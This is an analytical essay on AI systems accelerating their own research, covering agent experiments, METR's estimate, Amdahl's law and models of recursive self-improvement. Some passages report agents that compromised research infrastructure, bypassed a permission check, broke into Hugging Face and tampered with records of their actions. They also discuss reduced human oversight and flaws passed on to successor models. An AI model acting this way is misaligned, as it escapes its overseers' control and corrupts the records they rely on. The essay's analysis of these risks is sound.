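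In a second experiment, agents had more freedom. They studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while Claude-powered agents closed 97%. If the weak model had scored 60 points and the strong model trained on correct answers had scored 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

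The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. They had 800 cumulative hours, around ten times as many as two people working a normal week, but the computing was fairly cheap at about $18,000. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the loop was closed only within limits they had set.

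On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave Claude Code in their ordinary work, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether sessions had succeeded, and it may share some blind spots with the copy that did the work. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, which would normally take two or three days.

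OpenAI reported similar progress in September. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, whereas before June they had run for less time than the staff worked. These figures measure running time, so 3.1 agent-days don't necessarily produce as much as 3.1 days of human work.

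Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power.

### Choosing the next step

Both companies' models most clearly lack research taste, the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic tested part of this ability using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction before getting back on track. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of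 the time for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview.

The researcher was known to have chosen badly at these moments. Anthropic reports in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time at another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong.

The choice of moments affects the result. If two equally good researchers make different mistakes, the second will look better than the first at moments when the first went wrong, and worse at moments chosen for the first's best decisions. If both selections are equally strict, someone who wins 64% of the first comparison might win about 36% of the second. The models won 20%, well below that, which suggests that their judgement was still worse than the researchers'.

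A rough calculation points the same way. Suppose every decision resembles one of the two sets, and a share *p* of them are moments when the researcher goes astray. The model then has the better idea

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

of the time, which is more than half only if *p* is above 68%. Few researchers go wrong that often.

Hindsight could distort both results. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had failed in one set and worked in the other, while nobody had tried the model's suggestions. So 64% may be too high and 20% too low. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more reliable than either figure because both models were tested on the same moments. If the 51% and 64% results are independent, the improvement is about twice its standard error. Mythos Preview was therefore probably better than Opus 4.5, but it's unclear by how much.

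### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

A later benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), avoids the hindsight problem by running the experiments. It gave models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The models could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code, so a model gained little from being a better programmer. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip.

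The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and had the same budget. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

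The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, so recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than their predecessors did. Their final scores, measured against the experts', have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The faster growth in the compute multiplier would benefit a company short of computing power, but the growth in final scores matters more if further progress depends on results that experts couldn't get at all.

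Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by using a model to classify 540 final submissions. They found no major component that was new to the literature, either in these or in the human experts' submissions. The AI and the experts both mostly combined known methods, though a short project on a single chip may be a poor test of whether either can invent new ones.

The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models also did worse when the researchers hid the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on four problems, which are too few to rule out chance. No experts tried the problems with the scoring method hidden.

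TasteVal gives every model a problem to work on. Anthropic used a separate benchmark, TASTE, to try to measure how well models choose problems themselves. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and models have to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so even a perfect score would show only that a model shares researchers' preferences.

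### Where people still decide

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This is limited evidence that agents do little of the planning, because a decision that redirects a month of work may take only one sentence. OpenAI also states directly that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

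In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It did so after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it put further security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power going to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in a week. So people could stop one line of research, but other models quickly took up about 85% of the computing power freed from Astra-class training.

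People also set the success criteria, at least for the larger projects. They wrote the rubric for the weak-supervisor experiment and the correctness checks for the optimisation test. In the harder version of TasteVal, models that had to guess the criterion almost always built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real scores poorly.

Code review is the human job under the most immediate pressure. If an engineer used to spend 10% of the week checking colleagues' code and the amount of code grows eightfold, checking it all with the same care would take 80% of the week. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs before merging it. Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This saves time, but when the same model writes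 and reviews the code, it may miss its own mistakes, as happened with the self-judging systems that Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied.

A sceptic can accept the evidence about coding and still argue that people do the part that matters. Anthropic replies that major new ideas, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, are years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. This is a fair account of much AI research, but somebody still has to choose which incremental changes deserve an expensive experiment. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so choosing well probably matters more than before.

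### METR's estimate

METR has since examined how fast Anthropic as a whole is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment for the work.

It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models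 from other developers gave 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That explanation is much harder to defend when unreleased internal models are included.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. This guess is much less certain than the acceleration itself, and outsiders can't examine the case for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

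AI did not produce every recent gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to "human research, not AI assistance". *When AI builds itself* doesn't explain how Anthropic made the model so much better than its predecessors. METR likewise thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

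Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's full rule, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and computing power a factor of 1.37. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half.

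METR could answer that AI was still the reason for buying the extra computers. That may be true, but expansion that depends on a larger budget is a weaker form of feedback than getting more from the same resources, and it can stop if the funding runs out.

### How much AI would have to help

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the researchers' speedup by working backwards from METR's result. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so with compute growing as before, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Discovering methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to around 10 times because faster progress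 uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times.

This is far above the 2.5 or so that Kwa considered a reasonable estimate in July. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If the calculation starts from METR's alternative figure of 1.4 instead of 2, methods would have to improve about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labour speed-up of only about 3, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

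Some observers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. According to *RSI is the new AGI*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick described *When AI builds itself* as "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". METR's findings partly counter that suspicion. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. If anything, the public version understated the acceleration. Still, Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and a more sceptical reader might find the missing evidence less convincing.

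### What would establish recursion

Anthropic is improving recursively only if its current models help produce the next one and the next one is better at that job. METR's assessment addresses the first condition. TasteVal is good evidence for the second, at least for small experiments, because it works much like a swap test. Successive models tackle the same problems with the same coding agent and computing power, and the newer ones need less of that computing power. Together, METR's assessment and TasteVal make a reasonable case that feedback exists at Anthropic. They don't show how much of each model's improvement as a researcher came from its predecessor, since people, money and larger training runs also contributed.

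A company could measure its models' contribution to AI research more directly by randomly assigning research problems to teams that use either its newest model or one from a year earlier. The teams would have similar staff and equal computing power for experiments. The company could then apply each team's discoveries to a training run and measure how much less computation the run needed to reach the same capability. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would show whether their contribution was growing.

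Trials that take AI away altogether have become difficult to run. Kwa reports that METR could not run a proper one because developers preferred to use AI. Researchers might object less to using an older model, but a company in a close race would be reluctant to give half its teams worse tools.

None of this would amount to AI improving itself without human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it would work under human supervision. According to Axios, Jack Clark went further in May 2026, putting the odds above 60% that some model will handle all of its successor's training before 2029. To do that, models would have to choose which problems to work on, and so far they have predicted what experienced researchers would prefer little better than chance.

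## The fully automated research loop, and what removing humans changes

A company that automated everything except the choice of problems would still have to wait for people to choose them. Automating the last human step can therefore matter far more than automating the first, even if both steps take the same amount of time.

Suppose an AI research project takes people 100 days, working through one task after another, and AI does each task it takes on 100 times as fast. Automating ten days of the human work then saves 9.9 days. If people were doing all the work before, the project shortens from 100 days to 90.1, and research runs about 1.1 times as fast as before. If AI was already doing everything else, the project shortens from 10.9 days to 1, and research runs about 11 times as fast as before.

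### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967. Let *h* be the share of the work that stays human, and let the rest run *s* times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so the speed-up is

*S* = 1/[*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*].

| Share of work still human | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
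|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 |
| None | 100 | No limit from human work |

If humans still do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 times to 10 times. Cutting the human share to 1% would raise the speed-up to 50 times with the AI the company already has.

With no human work left, computing power and the time that experiments take limit how fast research can go. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If a company spends a year on each new model, three months of it on training, doing everything else instantly would make the company only four times as fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers need a long time to learn whether a new algorithm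 has improved a model, and removing people doesn't shorten that wait.

### When the human share can change

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks done in sequence, but people who get faster tools usually change what they do. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people tend to use parallel computers to solve bigger problems rather than to finish the old ones sooner. Similarly, a laboratory with cheap AI labour might run a thousand experiments instead of ten, and spend less time deciding which to run.

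How much this helps depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which always stay human. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0 and 1. In a standard model of this kind, suppose that a fixed team concentrates on the human share *h* while AI does an unlimited amount of everything else. The speed-up then can't exceed

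(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With a human share of 10%, the speedup limit is 10 if σ is 0, meaning no task can replace another, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100. The same 10% of human work could therefore be a severe constraint or a fairly loose one. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on how strongly hard-to-automate tasks would hold back AI research.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, is less optimistic about reorganising work. Liang treats a task as *E* decisions, a fraction ν of which are new to the AI, so that a person has to specify what they want. The total human effort is

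*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*ₑ + *c*ₛ)*E*,

where the other three terms are the effort per decision of checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the task into pieces. In simulations where 30% of decisions were new, an ordinary agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a much better one needed 0.36. With either agent, a task twice as long took about twice the effort. On this model, human effort stops growing with the size of the task only when all four terms reach zero.

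Liang concedes that this follows almost directly from the assumptions, and that the sharp jump to zero is the prediction most likely to be wrong. An agent that learned as it worked would need less and less help. If the chance that it needed a person for the *n*th decision were 1/*n*, people would have to specify about 7 of the first thousand decisions and 14 of the first million.

Human effort per decision can also become very small without reaching zero. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a person who wants an 80% chance of an error-free stretch has to check about every 22 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the interval rises to about 223 steps. By Amdahl's law, this tenfold reduction in checking can speed up the loop considerably when human work limits the pace.

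### Bostrom's crossover

Amdahl's law treats human work as a step that everything has to pass through. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated it as one contribution among several. He wrote

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into progress. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise when AI reached human level, because its abilities would attract investment. It would rise faster after the "crossover", when the system's improvement starts to come mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it.

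Suppose outsiders contribute 10 units of effort and the system contributes as many units as its capability.

| Capability | Total effort | System's share | Extra effort if capability doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 (crossover) | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 91% |

The feedback strengthens gradually as the system passes the crossover, and the percentage growth rate may not rise. In this example, doubling capability always less than doubles the effort, so with constant recalcitrance the growth rate keeps falling. For it to rise, recalcitrance would have to fall, or the system's contribution would have to grow faster than its capability.

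Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall, partly because a human-level AI could quickly learn a great deal by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the guide replied that an AI would probably have read most of it before reaching human level, which is roughly what happened with language models. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom as saying that his equations were "intended for illustration only", and he acknowledged that treating intelligence as a single quantity was a simplification.

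The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time on searches. They would save 0.05% of their time, so Google would make its next improvement about 0.05% faster. Its employees would become nearly 10% more productive only if Google's products did almost all of their work and all improved by 10%.

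Bostrom's equation and Amdahl's law imply very different effects for the last 1% of human work. If people's effort is added to the AI's, as in Bostrom's equation, losing that 1% slows progress by about 1%. If every result has to pass through people, the same 1% can halve the speed, as in the table for Amdahl's law. AI companies have both kinds of human work. A researcher who suggests one more idea adds to the total, while a manager who must approve each training run can delay all the work that follows.

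### Four ways to remove people

"Removing humans" can mean at least four things.

| What people no longer do | What they can still do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Choose the work, check it and reject it | Choosing and checking take up most of their time |
| Choose directions | Refuse a result or stop a project | AI decides what its successor should be good at |
| Approve changes | Audit changes later and undo them | A bad change can take effect before anyone sees it |
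| Follow what the AI is doing | Look at outcomes, or shut everything down | Approval and audits are worth much less |

These changes needn't happen in this order. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, nobody approved new improvers during a run, but the improvers were short enough for a person to read afterwards. A manager could also approve every change to a system that nobody on the team understands. A company could bring back approvals with a new policy, but it couldn't restore lost expertise so easily. Chan and colleagues worry that people will lose both the chances and the skill to find problems as they do less AI research.

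Each kind of removal can also be partial. Gong and colleagues consider a loop more closed when AI handles more of its steps, including setting its own tasks. A company might let AI handle every step for low-level chip code but very few for a large training run. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

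In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call research "automatable" when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, companies might employ people to do the research because of regulation or because they are slow to change.

### How much human approval slows a loop

A one-day review makes a 100-day cycle 1% longer but doubles the length of a one-day cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the loop once. This can be seconds for a change to a harness, months for better pre-training, and decades for a new way of making chips. A person could therefore approve every large training run with little delay, but approving every edit would badly slow an agent that changes its harness every few minutes.

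People can also review changes while the AI keeps working. Suppose an AI makes one change a day, each building on the last, and each review takes a week. If the AI waits for every review, it makes one change every eight days. If it continues working, and there are enough reviewers to start a new review each day, it still makes one change a day. But when reviewers reject a change, they also have to discard the seven built on it. If they reject one change in twenty, the laboratory keeps about 19 changes from every 27 days of work. That is roughly 70% of the speed it would have with no review, compared with about 12% if the AI waited.

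This is close to what Chen and colleagues call a human on the loop. It works well for software that a company can restore to an earlier version, but badly if an unreviewed change can do something irreversible, such as leaking a model's weights.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes the argument further by separating a loop's effectiveness from its autonomy. He defines "operational closure", χ, as the share of the potential gains from better AI that make it through evaluation and training into the next system. It is different from a closed loop, since people may do some of the work. His measure of whether improvements feed on themselves is

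*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is the amount by which more capable AI could raise research productivity, and σ is now the rate at which further progress gets harder. As with Yudkowsky's *k*, gains build on themselves if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose *a* is 3 and σ is 2. A laboratory with good human reviewers might carry 80% of the potential gains into its next model, giving *R* = 1.2 and a self-amplifying loop. A fully autonomous laboratory might lose half of the gains because its tests accept too many bad changes, giving *R* = 0.75, which is too low for self-amplification. These figures are made up, and Burtsev has no direct measurements of the quantities, but they show why removing humans could weaken a loop if humans are better than the AI at deciding which changes to keep.

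If the AI produces more than its reviewers can check, as Anthropic has found with code, χ might fall even if the reviewers stay just as good. When research is very fast, the length of the cycle limits how quickly gains can amplify. In Burtsev's model, the maximum rate is ln *R* divided by the delay before an improvement leads to better research. Adding a week to a half-year delay lowers this rate by about 4%, compared with almost 90% for a one-day delay.

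Waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of each research round as the other steps speed up. Suppose each round improves a system by 10% and takes 100 days, 90 of them spent waiting for people. In a year, the system becomes about 1.4 times as capable. Without the waits, each round takes 10 days and the system becomes about 32 times as capable in a year, provided that improvements don't get harder to find.

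However, a company can remove those 90 days only once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible path in which the growth rate rises because AI is replacing people and the generation time is falling towards machine speed. Soon after people have left the loop, the growth rate levels off, and it stays high until the system nears some other limit. Whether a loop without people could speed up further depends on the returns to research effort and on computing power.

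### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic describes three possible futures in *When AI builds itself*. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading into this future. In the third, AI systems build their own successors.

| | People set direction | AI builds its successors |
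|---|---|---|
| What people do | Choose research directions and judge results | Mostly oversight, validation and verification |
| What limits the pace | Whatever hasn't sped up, such as code review | Computing power and the discovery of more efficient algorithms |
| How gains build up | Each person gets more done | Each model designs and refines the next |

Anthropic expects efficiency to compound even if people keep setting the direction, and suggests that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The larger figure looks doubtful under Amdahl's law. A hundredfold gain is possible only if the part people still do was at most 1% of the original work, and a thousandfold gain only if it was at most 0.1%. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a "single-digit" percentage of the work, which would limit the gain to between about 11 and 100 times.

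Anthropic could reasonably reply that companies will reorganise, and that a firm of 100,000 people wastes a lot of time on coordination that a firm of 100 avoids. But the larger figure depends on finding new ways to work as well as better models.

Anthropic expects people to oversee a growing "virtual lab" even when AI builds its own successors. The main difference is whether the lab's work has to wait for them. If AI chose every experiment but no new model could start training until a person approved it, people would not set the direction of research but could still slow it down. Anthropic's description doesn't specify how much power the overseers would have.

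Even a laboratory with no human delays would not speed up everything outside it. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election date set by a constitution. So AI research could become much faster while most people noticed a more gradual change.

### Less time to catch errors

Suppose people need 30 days to discover a serious flaw in a new model. A company that trains a successor every six months can find the flaw before the next model exists, but one that trains a successor every five days may have passed it on to six more models by then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that if capabilities jumped more between releases, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

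A model can pass on a flaw unintentionally. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The trick earns high scores, so the agent keeps using it, and a later model learns it from records of that work. Deleting the saved skill then no longer solves the problem, because the later model has already learned the trick. Gong and colleagues also cite evidence that one model can pass a trait to another through training data in which the trait isn't visible.

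The evidence is much stronger for the separate steps than for the whole chain. Gong and colleagues caution that the safety studies they discuss don't necessarily show that risks build up over repeated rounds of self-improvement.

Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could also deliberately "poison" the development of its successors. They describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Overseers of an automated laboratory would depend on the same kind of records, though these agents weren't building a successor.

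Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more common and harder to understand. Checks can keep flaws rare even if models inherit them. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw, and each successor inherits the flaw unless someone removes it. If checks remove an inherited flaw half the time, about 2% of models will have one in the long run. If they remove it only 5% of the time, about 17% will. With no effective checks, there is a 63% chance that the hundredth model has a flaw. Reaching the hundredth model would take 50 years at one model every six months, but less than a year and a half at one every five days.

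AI could do some of the checking at the same speed as the research. Anthropic thinks well-aligned models might find safety methods that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development. But a checker from the same family as the model it checks may have inherited the same flaw, and Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem.

Human checks add proportionally the least delay where the loop is already slow. A week of review before a three-month training run adds about 8% to the time and could stop a flaw from reaching the next model, but only if the reviewers understand the current model and the AI's plans for its successor well enough to recognise the flaw.

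## Whether a closed loop would speed up or slow down

Taking people out of the loop speeds it up once, by removing their delays. After that, it keeps speeding up only if the system's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

### The proportionality premise

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out Good's argument as a series of premises. He defined "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" as one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that it will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

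The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators. If the thesis holds, this AI+ can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the 49th successor will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first AI+. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain over the creators will never exceed about 21%.

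The thesis doesn't imply acceleration, because a 10% gain per generation is steady exponential growth if every generation takes equally long. Chalmers gets the acceleration from a separate assumption about faster hardware. In his "speed explosion", human-level machines double the speed of processors every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so speed would become infinite within four years if nothing else limited it. For this to happen, chip factories would have to speed up as much as the designers.

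Chalmers defends proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The comparison is weak evidence about machines far above human level, and Turing built on other people's work.

The result also depends on the scale of measurement, as with Elo ratings in chess. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument would fail on some scales, such as a logarithmic one. He also restates the argument without referring to intelligence. This version requires an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of that ability. It also requires a link between that ability and something we care about, such as science.

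That link could be weak. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" capabilities that matter to the economy. A loop could accelerate on narrow capabilities while broad ones improved much more slowly.

### A model with fixed hardware

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces Chalmers's premise with a quantity researchers can try to measure. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed, then examines whether software improvements alone could keep accelerating.

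Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on the same chips. *S* doubles if the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or if the researchers improve in some other way that is equally useful. Let *R* be all the research done so far. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times *S* doubles when *R* doubles once, so

*S* = *R*^*r*.

New research adds to *R* at a rate proportional to *S*. To double *S*, the total *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

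2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Software after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 | 13 times better |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 47 times better |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 4,600 times better |
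| 2 | 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | Infinite from day 102 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 | Infinite from day 81 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, including those where software goes to infinity. At *r* = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the number of researchers has grown by 100%. At *r* = 0.5, the two effects together make software improve by the same absolute amount every month.

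The model stops working where it predicts infinities. Only a finite number of programs can run on a fixed set of chips, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. The model also assumes that ten researchers do as much in one month as one researcher does in ten. If parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work, all the rows move closer to the steady growth of *r* = 1.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort going into it has grown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* frames the question as "foom" or "fizzle", labels it takes from Ajeya Cotra. Forethought collects these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

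| Area | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Amount of data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical conditions | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives the most weight to its estimate for image recognition, which uses the number of people publishing on the subject as a proxy for research effort. The estimate's 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with a closed loop either slowing down or speeding up. The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is about 4, which comes from dividing the 28% yearly efficiency gain of typical algorithms by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

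Forethought's best guess for *r* in AI is between 1 and 4. This includes a possible doubling for gains made after the main training, such as better harnesses, and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. Adjusting upward is reasonable, but the size of these adjustments is mostly judgement. Without them, the estimates most relevant to AI are not far above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) also point out, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that a count of papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from image recognition, and that a count of one company's staff leaves out academics whose work the company uses. If research outside the companies grew more slowly than research inside them, the true *r* would be higher than the estimates. They object that in most of these models AI researchers become more numerous rather than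 more intelligent, when even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, probably wouldn't achieve much.

### Whether AI researchers need more computers

A more serious problem is that AI companies' computing power grew rapidly while their software was improving. Some of the progress these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments.

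Ho and Whitfill estimate *r* again using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. On a continuously compounded scale, its spending on computing power grew at about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while the efficiency of language-model training grew at about 1.1. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, roughly matching their shares of research spending. The combined inputs then grew at about 1.15, so *r* is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

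But only the labour grows in a software-only loop. With these weights, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same computers raises the rate of research by only 2^(1/3), or 26%. Progress therefore accelerates only if a third of *r* exceeds 1. If *r* is 0.96, a third of it is 0.32, and each doubling of software would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. The same correction puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including those based on counting papers, which had been above 1.

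The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gave labour an exponent of 0.55, progress would accelerate if *r* were above about 1.8, compared with a threshold of 3 here. Forethought's range for *r*, 1 to 4, includes values above and below both thresholds.

Both rules also assume that labour's weight stays the same when there is vastly more of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, drop that assumption and estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily labour can replace research computing. If the two start out equally important and labour grows a millionfold while computing power stays fixed, their formula gives these results:

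| σ | Growth in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | About 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps how much extra researchers can add. An explosion is then possible only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans would eventually cause an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. When σ is above 1, their condition for an explosion is the same as Forethought's.

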